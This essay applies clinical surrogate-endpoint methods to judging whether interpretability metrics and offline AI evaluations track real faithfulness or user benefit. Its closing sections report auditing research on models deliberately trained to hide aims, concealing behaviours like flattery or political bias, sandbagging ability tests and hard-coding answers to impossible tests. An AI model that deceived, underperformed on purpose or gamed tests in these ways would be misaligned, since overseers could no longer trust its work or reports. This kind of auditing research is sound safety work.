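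*Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2015) applies the method to treatment after colon cancer surgery. The surrogate is three-year survival without recurrence, and the outcome is five-year survival. Some patients would reach three years without recurrence whichever treatment they received, and some would not reach it with either. Others would reach it only with the new treatment, and perhaps a few only without it.

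A good surrogate should satisfy two conditions. The treatment should have no average effect on survival among patients whose surrogate it does not change (causal necessity), and it should have an effect among patients whose surrogate it changes (causal sufficiency).

Nobody can see which stratum a patient belongs to. A treated patient without a recurrence might have avoided one anyway, and researchers cannot rerun the three years without the drug. Wolfson and Henn point out that even an infinitely large trial would not solve this problem without further assumptions. One common assumption is that the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate. Another is that every untreated patient has the same surrogate value, which is plausible if the surrogate is the blood level of a substance that the body makes only from the drug.

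Jiang and colleagues learn more by combining trials. Suppose that treated patients without a recurrence are a mixture of people who would have avoided one anyway and people whom the treatment saved from one. In one trial the mixture is 80% to 20%, and 84% of these patients survive to five years. In another the mixture is 50% to 50%, and 75% survive. If survival within each group is the same in both trials, we can solve two equations to find that it is 90% for those who would have avoided a recurrence anyway and 60% for those the treatment saved from one. Two trials are enough if the treatment never worsens the surrogate, because researchers can then work out the mixtures from the data. Without that assumption, the method needs at least three trials.

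Jiang and colleagues analyzed data from ten colon cancer trials and found it untenable to assume that treatment never worsened the surrogate. They also found that the surrogate satisfied both causal necessity and causal sufficiency. Their conclusion assumes that survival within each stratum was similar across trials, which they could not test directly.

### Ruling out the paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defined the surrogate paradox and showed that the earlier criteria do not exclude it. The paradox can occur with surrogates that meet the no-leftover criterion, with those that satisfy Frangakis and Rubin's conditions, and even with strong surrogates, where the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

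That last result can occur even though a strong surrogate leaves no room for a harmful side effect. Suppose a treatment raises the surrogate by 3 points in half the patients, and each point improves their outcome by 0.1. In the other half, it lowers the surrogate by 1 point, and each point improves their outcome by 1.0. On average, the treatment raises the surrogate by 1 point, and a point improves the outcome by 0.55. Yet the outcome improves by 0.3 in the first half and worsens by 1 in the second, so the average effect is −0.35. Causal sufficiency does not rule this out, because it requires the treatment to affect the outcome when it changes the surrogate but does not specify the direction.

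Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways the surrogate paradox can arise. The treatment's direct effect on the outcome can outweigh its effect through the surrogate, an unmeasured common cause of the surrogate and the outcome can distort the relationship between them, or the treatment can improve the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others.

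The statistician Tyler VanderWeele gave conditions in 2013 that are sufficient to exclude all of these. In words, they are:

- At any given surrogate value, the treatment does not worsen the expected outcome.
- On either treatment, a higher surrogate value does not worsen the expected outcome.
- The treatment shifts the whole distribution of surrogate values upwards, or at least moves no part of it down.

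Each condition must hold within every group of patients who share the same common causes, W. In symbols, $E(T \mid Z, S, W)$ must not fall as Z or S rises, and $P(S > s \mid Z, W)$ must not fall as Z rises, for any value s. CAST's drugs would violate the first condition because they had a harmful effect of their own. The treatment in the two-group example violates the last condition because half the patients lose a surrogate point, and an average improvement is not enough to satisfy it.

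Researchers rarely know every common cause, so conditions that refer only to measured quantities are more practical. Ma and colleagues describe a set by Wu, He and Geng from 2011. At every surrogate value, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones, and in at least one of the two groups the outcome must not get worse as the surrogate rises. If the treatment also shifts the whole surrogate distribution upwards, its total effect cannot be harmful. If untreated patients' outcomes rise with the surrogate, raising their surrogate values to match the treated group cannot lower their average outcome. Replacing their outcomes with those of treated patients at the same surrogate values cannot lower the average either. This holds whether or not there is a hidden common cause. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also provides conditions that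 researchers can test on observed data.

The eye trial meets the Wu conditions, with placebo as the better option. Fewer patients on placebo had early loss, and placebo patients also did slightly better than interferon patients, both among those with early loss and among those without it. Chance could explain the small differences within each group. Still, the surrogate gave the correct direction of the treatment effect even though it explained less than half of it, and the direction may be all that someone choosing between two treatments needs.

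Even when the average effect has the right sign, some patients can be worse off. Ma and colleagues call this the individual surrogate paradox and illustrate it with warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding. In one of their constructed examples, the treatment never worsens a patient's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens a patient's outcome, and the no-leftover criterion holds, yet the treatment harms 23.5% of patients while helping slightly on average. Using data from 2,856 people with diabetes, they estimated that intensive control of blood sugar would make eye disease progress in 3.3% to 10.5% of patients who would otherwise have avoided it. The same concern applies to a safety team that relies on the explanation of one dangerous behaviour, because a better average score does not guarantee that this explanation improved.

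All these conditions involve outcomes under the treatment in question. Researchers can check them for past drugs, but for a new drug they have to assume that the relationships stay the same.

### Correlation between metrics and faithfulness

Task difficulty can be a confounder in interpretability, as general health is in medicine. When a behaviour has a simple mechanism that almost any method can describe well, both the metric and the real faithfulness are high, and when the mechanism is complicated, both are low. The two will then correlate across tasks even if the metric is useless for choosing a method. Here are some invented scores for two circuit-finding methods on models whose mechanisms are known.

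| Task | Method | Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Old | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | New | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Hard | Old | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hard | New | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Across the four rows, the correlation between the metric and faithfulness is about 0.95. But on both tasks, switching to the new method raises the metric and lowers faithfulness. A researcher who reported only the correlation would recommend the wrong method. The relevant evidence is how the metric and faithfulness change within each task when the method changes.

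### What mediation means for a metric

Medical surrogates such as blood pressure can mediate an effect because they are part of the patient's body. An interpretability metric is usually a measurement that researchers take of an explanation after a method has produced it. If a software bug added 0.1 to every score, the explanations would be as faithful as before, so it makes no literal sense to ask how much of an improvement in faithfulness the metric mediated.

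*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* presents causal diagrams that range from full mediation, in which the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate, to a case in which the treatment affects the two independently. An interpretability metric fits neither extreme, because changing the method changes the explanation, and the explanation's content then determines both its score and its faithfulness. The explanation is a common cause of the two, much as health was in the drug example, but here the treatment, which is the change of method, acts through the common cause.

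A property of the explanation can still be the mediator. For a circuit, it might be the share of the components the model uses for the task that the circuit includes. The metric then measures that property, and is useful as long as it responds to little else. A new method can raise the score by finding more of these components, or by adding others that help reproduce the output but that the model doesn't use for the task. When the mechanism is known, researchers can check which happened.

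However, reconstruction error does influence the explanation, because developers train SAEs partly to reduce it. The ICML talk's warning about hard optimisation therefore applies, and a correlation measured among SAEs not trained on a particular score is weak evidence about SAEs trained on it.

### Which criteria survive

Freedman's proportion measures the share of an effect that passes through a surrogate. It does not apply to interpretability metrics, because no effect passes through the metric. Researchers could still calculate the number, but it would not represent a share of any effect.

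The no-leftover criterion still holds as a statement about prediction. Once researchers know an explanation's score, learning which method produced it should not change their estimate of its faithfulness. The invented methods above fail this test: on the hard task, the new one scores 0.60 with a faithfulness of 0.40, while the old one scores only 0.50 with a faithfulness of 0.45. Fluoride failed in a similar way, because treated patients had weaker bone than untreated patients with the same bone density. The statistical warning from the eye trial still applies. Researchers who have only a few explanations of known faithfulness should report how large a difference between methods is consistent with their data, not just that they failed to find one.

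Principal stratification is easier to apply in interpretability than in medicine. Wolfson and Henn note that some statisticians object to mediation analysis because it involves setting a biomarker to a chosen value, which may be implausible. Principal stratification, Frangakis and Rubin's approach, requires only that researchers can change the treatment. In medicine, one of each patient's two surrogate values is always missing, but interpretability researchers can run the old and new methods on the same model and the same behaviour and record both scores. They can then sort the behaviours by how the score changed. On average, faithfulness should stay the same where the score did and rise where the score rose. The requirement must specify the direction because a metric that rose whenever faithfulness fell could still satisfy causal sufficiency.

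The Wu conditions also apply here. At each score, explanations from the new method should be at least as faithful as those from the old one, and for at least one of the methods, higher scores should never go with lower faithfulness. If the new method also shifts the whole distribution of scores upwards, average faithfulness cannot fall. VanderWeele's conditions are less practical because researchers would have to hold fixed common causes that include most of what makes explanations differ.

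To apply any of these checks, researchers need to know how faithful the explanations from both the old and new methods are. They cannot tell from evidence on the old method alone whether the new method's explanations score well without being faithful.

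## How is a surrogate validated across many trials?

To validate a surrogate across many trials, statisticians measure the treatment's effect on both the surrogate and the true endpoint in each trial, then check whether the effects on the surrogate predict the effects on the true endpoint. A single trial is not enough, however many patients it has, because it gives only one pair of effects.

*The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) set out the method on which much later work builds. One of its examples uses the time until advanced ovarian cancer progresses as a surrogate for survival. In two large trials, adding a third chemotherapy drug raised the logarithm of time to progression by 0.228 and the logarithm of survival by 0.149, a ratio of 0.65. Multiplying another treatment's effect on progression by 0.65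 to predict its effect on survival assumes that every treatment lies on the line through the origin and this single point.

### The meta-analytic method

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies. This one starts by estimating both effects within each trial. For patient j in trial i, let Z be 1 for the new treatment and 0 for the control:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

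Here α_i is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and β_i is its effect on the true endpoint. The μ terms are the control group's averages, and the ε terms are each patient's deviations from their group's average.

The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the patients' departures, ε_S and ε_T. It measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients on the same treatment. In the ovarian cancer trials the correlation was 0.94, so the individual-level R² was about 0.89.

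The next step is to model the two effects jointly. Each trial's effects vary around the overall averages α and β, so that α_i = α + a_i and β_i = β + b_i. In its simpler form, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between these deviations:

$$R^2_{trial} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

The full version also uses the control group's average surrogate value as a predictor. In both versions, the trial-level R² describes true effects, but researchers have only estimates, which are less precise in small trials. The joint model therefore treats the observed variation as real differences between trials plus sampling error, and calculates R² from the real differences alone.

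If the effects were known exactly, the surrogate would reduce the variance of the predicted effect on the true endpoint to 1 − R² times its original value. An R² of 0.75 removes three-quarters of the variance but only halves the standard deviation, so even a fairly high R² can leave a wide range of possible effects.

The two kinds of R² can differ widely. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes an analysis of 12 trials in which patients with breast cancer received drugs before surgery. The surrogate was pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive tumour remained at surgery. Patients who achieved it had less than half the rate of relapse or death of those who did not. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.25, so a drug's effect on complete response barely predicted its effect on relapse and death. By contrast, survival without recurrence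 was a good surrogate for overall survival in eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, with a trial-level R² of 0.85.

Eight or twelve trials is not many, and some analyses have fewer. Buyse and colleagues had only four ovarian cancer trials, too few to fit the model, so they split the two larger ones by treatment centre and obtained 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, had the same problem with five schizophrenia trials. The full model did not converge with trials as the units, and they warned that a regression on five points could give overly optimistic values. They also tried using the 176 doctors who treated the patients as units, which consistently gave a lower trial-level R². But some of these doctors had treated only two patients, so the estimates within each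 unit were poor.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Researchers cannot tell from a trial-level R² how large an improvement in the surrogate they need to see. In 2006 Burzykowski and Buyse proposed the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict, with stated confidence, a benefit on the true endpoint. To find it, they calculate a prediction interval for the effect on the true endpoint at each possible effect on the surrogate. The threshold is the effect on the surrogate at which the lower end of that interval reaches zero.

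The threshold is in the surrogate's units, so researchers can compare it with what treatments achieve. If a blood test must improve by 40 points and no drug has ever improved it by more than 15, the test is useless as a surrogate for those drugs. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that this can happen even when R² is close to 1. They also distinguish a threshold that treats the fitted relationship as known from a more realistic one that allows for the limited number of trials. A surrogate can look promising on the first, more optimistic threshold and fail on the second, in which case more trials might let it pass.

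### What the ISPOR task force recommends

In 2026 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published recommendations for agencies that assess whether new treatments are worth paying for. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, uses three levels of evidence. The table adds what each level would mean for an interpretability metric.

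| Level | In medicine | In interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Across randomised trials, effects on the surrogate predict effects on the true endpoint | Across comparisons of methods, changes in the metric predict changes in faithfulness |
| 2 | Across patients, the surrogate goes with the true endpoint | Across explanations, higher scores go with greater faithfulness |
| 3 | Biology gives a reason to expect the relationship | The metric's design gives a reason to expect the relationship |

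The task force's example is LDL cholesterol as a surrogate for death. LDL's role in artery disease provides level 3 evidence, and an association between patients' cholesterol and their death rates provides level 2. For level 1, it cites trials of statins, in which a larger fall in LDL predicted a larger survival benefit. Torcetrapib also lowered LDL, but more patients died, which shows why the task force wants evidence specific to the type of treatment.

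The task force considers biological plausibility necessary but not sufficient. It recommends estimating both the individual-level and the trial-level association, and treats the trial-level one as more important for decisions. It considers ordinary unweighted regression of the true-endpoint effects on the surrogate effects unsuitable because this treats the estimates as exact. It considers weighting trials by the precision of their true-endpoint results better, but this still ignores the error in the surrogate effects and the correlation between the two errors. The task force recommends using models that account for both and carrying the remaining uncertainty into predictions.

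Agencies disagree about how strong the association must be. Only Germany's sets a minimum correlation, while guidance for Britain's NICE suggests that a cut-off may be unnecessary and that the predictions and their uncertainty matter more. The second approach seems better suited to interpretability, where the result of a wrong choice might range from a slightly worse research tool to a missed danger.

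There are rarely enough suitable trials. Ideally, they would test treatments with the same mechanism in the same population, with effects that vary enough to reveal a relationship. When such trials are scarce, Bujkiewicz and colleagues suggest models that borrow information from other drug classes without assuming that the relationship is the same in each. These models need at least three classes and a fairly large number of trials. The task force also argues that researchers have an ethical duty to make patient-level data from every randomised trial available, because surrogates can't be fully validated without it.

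### From drugs to language-model products

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Mårten Schultzberg, Spotify, October 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent and wants to change its prompt. It can score the new version offline on a set of test questions, or run an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares the results. The offline evaluation is the surrogate. The true endpoint is whether customers' problems stay solved for a week without help from a human. Each change to the product counts as one trial.

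Teams usually validate an evaluation by checking that its scores agree with human labels or that it ranks models as people do. Neither check shows that a change that raises the score will help users. To show that, a team needs a record of past changes that measures each change's effect on both the score and users. The next change must also come from the same population as the recorded ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the paper.

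### Why neither kind of surrogacy implies the other

A surrogate can meet all four Prentice criteria in every trial and still be useless for predicting treatment effects. Schultzberg proves this with a constructed example. In each trial, the treatment raises the surrogate by δ, which is either 1 or 2 points. Each point then changes the outcome by c/δ, where c is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each trial. The treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so nothing is left over once the surrogate is known. But the total effect on the outcome is

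$$\delta \times \frac{c}{\delta} = c$$

which is equally likely to be a benefit or a harm whether the surrogate rose by 1 point or 2.

In the converse example, a treatment raises both the surrogate and the outcome by the same amount δ, which differs between trials, and independent noise affects each patient's surrogate and outcome. The treatment's effects on the surrogate and the outcome are equal in every trial, so the trial-level R² is 1. But the no-leftover criterion fails, because a treated patient's expected outcome is higher by δ than that of an untreated patient with the same surrogate value. The noise that made their surrogate values equal doesn't affect the outcome.

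A surrogate whose meaning reverses at random between trials is an extreme case. The converse is more common, since almost any surrogate is a noisy measurement. It also means that an interpretability metric that fails the no-leftover criterion could still be reliable for choosing between methods.

### Working through the arithmetic

In Schultzberg's support-agent example, the true R² between evaluation effects and online effects is 0.6. The true evaluation effects have a variance of 4, in squared percentage points. Each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, which adds a variance of 1, so only 4/5 = 0.8 of the observed variance is real. This share is the measurement's reliability. The online effects have a variance of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.3 points, which adds another 0.09, so their reliability is 0.5. A team that ignored the noise would find

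$$R^2_{observed} = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

and might discard a useful evaluation. The correction is to subtract the noise variances from the observed ones before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average. The corrected estimate was too high by only 0.03, but it still typically missed by about 0.17.

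The corrected figures also give the surrogate threshold effect. The average change in this example improves the evaluation by 0.5 points and the online outcome by 0.05. For a change with an observed evaluation gain of x, the predicted online effect is

$$0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

with a standard deviation of 0.216 around the prediction. Under a normal distribution, the risk that the true effect is zero or negative falls to 10% when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277. Solving for x gives 2.94 points. The team can ship changes that gain at least this much, abandon those that lose more than 3.02 points, and run A/B tests on the rest. It would still have to test about 80% of changes.

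| True R² | Gain needed at 10% risk | Share of changes shipped at 10% risk | Gain needed at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 6.28 points |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 3.79 points |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 2.35 points |

A more precise evaluation also lowers the threshold. When R² is 0.6 and risk is 10%, halving the evaluation's standard error lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points, and doubling the standard error raises it to 5.18.

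A precise estimate can still be biased. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and its error rates may differ between the old and new versions. In one of Schultzberg's calculations, the judge is three percentage points less likely to mark a good answer as good when it comes from the new version. A real improvement of 2 points then appears as a loss of 0.25 points, and adding test questions makes the team more confident in the wrong conclusion. Interpretability researchers who use language models to grade explanations run the same risk if the grader scores one method's style more favourably.

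### How R² can mislead

Pooling different kinds of change can create a strong relationship that exists in none of them. Take two classes of change in which evaluation effects and online effects are unrelated, each with a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3, and in the other both average +3. When a team pools them, the gap between the classes adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9, so

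$$R^2_{pooled} = \frac{9^2}{10 \times 10} = 0.81$$

even though R² is zero in each class. The evaluation can distinguish the good class from the bad one, but is useless within either.

This could easily happen in interpretability. If researchers pooled tests against random importance values, like those of Chan and colleagues, with comparisons between two serious methods, they could get a high R² that comes entirely from the easy cases.

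Measuring the evaluation and the outcome on the same sessions can also inflate R², because their errors may correlate and the standard correction does not remove this. In Schultzberg's simulations, a true R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.86 when the errors correlated at 0.3, and as 0.98 when they correlated at 0.5. Selection can inflate R² as well. Many teams run A/B tests only on changes that already looked good offline, and in one such case the corrected R² was 1 when the true value was 0.6. The interpretability literature is probably selected in a similar way, since people seldom publish a new method that scored worse than the old one.

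Schultzberg also analysed real headline experiments from the Upworthy Research Archive. Each had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After excluding faulty and small experiments, 183 tests remained, with one comparison from each. Reliability was 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could have hidden only about a third of the true R². Even after correcting for noise, R² was just 0.023, probably because the ratings rewarded headlines for not withholding the point to force a click, while the outcome was clicks. To ship a headline at 10% risk, a team would have needed a rating gain of 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100, so the rule sent every headline to an A/B test.

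### Acting on a surrogate hides later drift

Once a team starts shipping changes on the evaluation alone, it stops measuring their online effects. The support-agent team would run A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large score gains stopped helping customers, for example because engineers had learned to raise the judge's scores without improving the agent, the data from the remaining tests could look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that changes outside the tested range could have any failure rate without affecting what the team observes.

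In a simulation of this problem, evaluation gains beyond 2 points suddenly began to reduce the online benefit. The team had accepted a 10% risk for each change it shipped, but after this break, 31% of shipped changes brought no benefit or did harm. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of runs.

The remedy is to test a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise have shipped untested. Random selection makes these audits representative of everything the team ships. When the simulated team audited 40% of such changes, it detected the break in 96% of runs. Landesberg and Narayan propose a similar safeguard for automated judges. They check the judge against a small sample of expensive labels for each system or time period, and refuse to report a system's absolute score if the judge's average error differs from zero.

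Acting on a surrogate can also change its relationship to the outcome. A doctor who sees that a breast tumour has survived the first round of drugs may choose a more aggressive treatment after surgery, which can erase the survival gap that the surrogate had predicted. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a similar change in advanced colorectal cancer. Progression-free survival had a trial-level R² of 0.98 in ten trials from a time when patients had few options after their cancer progressed, but only 0.46 in a later analysis of 22 trials.

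An interpretability team that adopts a metric would face the same problem as the support-agent team, because it would stop checking explanations that score well. To audit the metric, the team would need new cases, chosen after developers had begun to optimise it, where the team could establish how faithful the high-scoring explanations are.

### What the method needs from interpretability

In an interpretability version of this analysis, each data point would compare two methods on one model and one task whose mechanism is known. It would include the change in the metric, the change in faithfulness, and a standard error for each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains these errors by treating an interpretability method as an estimator, which produces an explanation from a finite set of data. A different sample of prompts could give a different circuit. Researchers would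 therefore need to repeat each comparison with new prompts and random seeds, and ideally measure the metric and faithfulness on separate prompts so that their errors are independent.

Researchers would also need to validate the metric on the kind of claim they want to make. Chlenski and colleagues found that an open model can match a closed one in its predictions, or even in its mechanisms, but differ from it in which parts of the input mattered.

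In Schultzberg's simulations, the target was for no more than 5% of shipped changes to fail to help. With a true R² of 0.6, a rule fitted to 100 past changes missed that target 20% of the time, compared with 13% for 200 changes and 6% for 400. A few hundred comparisons within one class of method is therefore a sensible aim. A dozen could show little more than whether the relationship is very strong or nearly absent.

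The number of trials can also overstate the amount of evidence. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando to find quick metrics that could stand in for slow ones such as customer lifetime value. A few experiments had such large effects that, for the typical candidate metric, all 262 provided only about as much evidence as ten. In interpretability, four methods tested on 50 tasks give 300 pairwise comparisons, but at most 150 are independent, because on each task, comparing three of the methods with the fourth determines the other three comparisons. There may be fewer still if the 50 tasks come from five models, since tasks within a model share its quirks.

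Provenzano also found that removing shared sampling error, which the ISPOR task force recommends for estimating R², can make it harder to pick the best metric. In simulations based on the Zalando archive, comparing two candidate metrics on uncorrected data gave the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% under the most aggressive correction. At Zalando, the metrics that shared the most error with the slow metric also tended to track it best, so subtracting the shared error narrowed the gaps between candidates but left most of the noise. This pattern is specific to that archive, and the correction does better where shared error doesn't indicate how well a metric tracks the slow one. Interpretability researchers might reasonably use uncorrected data to shortlist metrics, but not to calculate a threshold for trusting one.

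Few suitable comparisons exist, mainly because few models have a known mechanism. Researchers have to build such a model or plant a mechanism in one, and then run at least two methods on it. Medical researchers can get more units to analyse by splitting trials into centres, and interpretability researchers could similarly split a model into behaviours. But they would then have less information about each unit, as happened in the schizophrenia analysis.

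### Sign agreement

For small collections of comparisons, a simpler summary is sign agreement, the share of comparisons in which the metric and the true endpoint rank the same option higher. The invented circuit-finding scores have a correlation of 0.95 but a sign agreement of zero, because the metric ranked the less faithful method higher both times.

Technology companies use related measures. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) sorts A/B tests by whether a quick metric and a slow one each rose significantly, fell significantly or did neither. It scores the quick metric higher for detecting effects and for moving in the same direction as the slow one. This score resembles Label Agreement, a measure from 2016.

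If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, sign agreement has a fixed relationship to the trial-level R²:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{R^2}}{\pi}$$

when the correlation is positive. An R² of 0.3 then corresponds to 68% agreement, 0.6 to 78% and 0.9 to 90%. The Upworthy value of 0.023 corresponds to 55%, barely better than tossing a coin.

Chance agreement can be higher than 50%. If new methods are more faithful than old ones in 90% of comparisons, a worthless metric that always ranks the new method higher scores 90%. Researchers should therefore compare the metric's score with that of the best rule that doesn't use the metric. Sign agreement also gives small and large errors the same weight, and it drops towards chance when the options are almost equally faithful. Reporting it separately for large and small differences in faithfulness would help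 with both problems.

Sign agreement is attractive mainly because researchers need to know only which of two explanations is more faithful, whereas for R² they also need to know by how much. Small samples still make the estimate imprecise. A metric that agrees with the truth in 16 of 20 comparisons has a sign agreement of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%.

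## What can serve as the true endpoint when a model's real computation is unknown?

Medical researchers can validate a metric by waiting for outcomes and counting them, but interpretability researchers have to compare theirs with some other criterion, and people can dispute whether that criterion measures faithfulness at all.

Researchers have four main options. They can build a model around a mechanism they chose, train a model to hide a behaviour and see who finds it, check whether an explanation predicts the effect of a new change, or test whether the explanation helps with a practical task.

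### Building a model around a known mechanism

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One such program calculates, at each position in a sequence, the fraction of symbols so far that are the letter x. Because the weights come from the program, researchers know what each part of the network does. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to designing a microscope without ever using it to look at something familiar.

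Compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero, and that their features never overlap, whereas features in trained networks often do. A method could rely on these properties to score well and then fail on an ordinary model.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow known programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. If it receives 1 and 2, but the researchers replace its sum with 7, the sum from a run on 3 and 4, it outputs 14. During training, they make the same swap inside the transformer. They give the component they assigned to the sum the activations it had in the run on 3 and 4, and adjust the weights until the transformer outputs 14 too.

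An earlier form of this training ignored the unassigned components, and some of them ended up affecting the output. Gupta and colleagues swap activations in those components too, and penalise any change in the output. They trained each of their main models until it passed both kinds of test every time on validation data. Of the 86 transformers in InterpBench, 85 follow Tracr programs. The other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in the language model GPT-2 for working out which of two people a sentence should name next. Training one of the main models usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU, so researchers could run the few hundred comparisons that trial-level validation needs.

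Even here, researchers know the circuit only for certain inputs and interventions. The training required components outside the circuit to stay constant across the task's inputs, but those components can still add a constant to the output. Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but that some components outside it also mattered when they used zeros. They acknowledge that the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but add that many researchers distrust ablation with zeros.

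The models are also tiny, and each performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these models will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model, but that doesn't follow for every method. Their training left very small gradients, which measure how the output responds to slight changes inside the network. They suspect that this put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, so such methods might do better on an ordinary model. The transformers also have too few features for a useful test of SAEs, so researchers test those on synthetic data with known features. For written explanations, researchers can create a reference by editing a model.

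### Hiding a behaviour for investigators to find

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that had a hidden aim of exploiting the system that scored it in training, and three of four teams found the aim. Later that year, Taylor and colleagues ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed on ability tests. Investigators who could only exchange text with those models could not reliably identify them.

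Games with human players are slow, and players who know the answer can't play again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent and created 56 models for it to audit. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and taught each one to some models through chats that demonstrated it and to others through fictional documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal the behaviour. One method used examples of evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions.

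The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. The table shows the average change in success rate when the agent also had one of five tools that read or altered activations.

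| How the model learned the behaviour | Concealment taught by example | Confessions also penalised |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From demonstrations | Roughly no change | −3.8 points |

A researcher who audited only the models in the top left cell would conclude that these tools help, but in the right-hand column they seem to hinder auditing. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can uncover a planted behaviour. Validation across many comparisons should therefore vary both the behaviour and the method used to plant it. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this because nobody knows which kind of training produces models most like those auditors will face in future.

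The success rate also depends on the investigator. One model wrote programs that passed impossible tests by hard-coding the expected answers. An SAE gave the investigating agent a good clue, features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to judging faithfulness by users' success applies to AI investigators too.

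In an auditing game, the researchers know which behaviour they planted but not how the weights produce it. The game can therefore show that a tool helped someone correctly describe what the model does, but not whether a proposed circuit produces that behaviour.

### Predicting what a change will do

An explanation should also help people predict what happens when something changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests this using behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B model gave the output range of a piece of code as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI investigator renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

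The investigator ran between 5 and 15 such edits for each odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools: SAEs, "activation oracles" that answer questions about activations, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

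None of the tools helped Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro make better predictions. All three kinds had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think they helped there because narrow training leaves odd traces. When a model has learned to keep a word secret, an investigator can look at which concepts are active as its reply begins and pick out any that don't appear in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

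A tool's output may be faithful even if it fails to improve predictions. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the true claims. That output could have described the activations correctly without helping anyone predict an edit's effect.

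Good predictions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so a model can learn to predict another model's behaviour from past examples without access to its internals.

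Predicting the effect of changes inside the model is a stricter test. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. If the claim is true, removing that direction should make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. The result still depends on which changes researchers try. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines an intervention score as an average over stated sets of inputs and interventions. Two teams that choose different sets therefore measure different quantities, even if they give them the same name.

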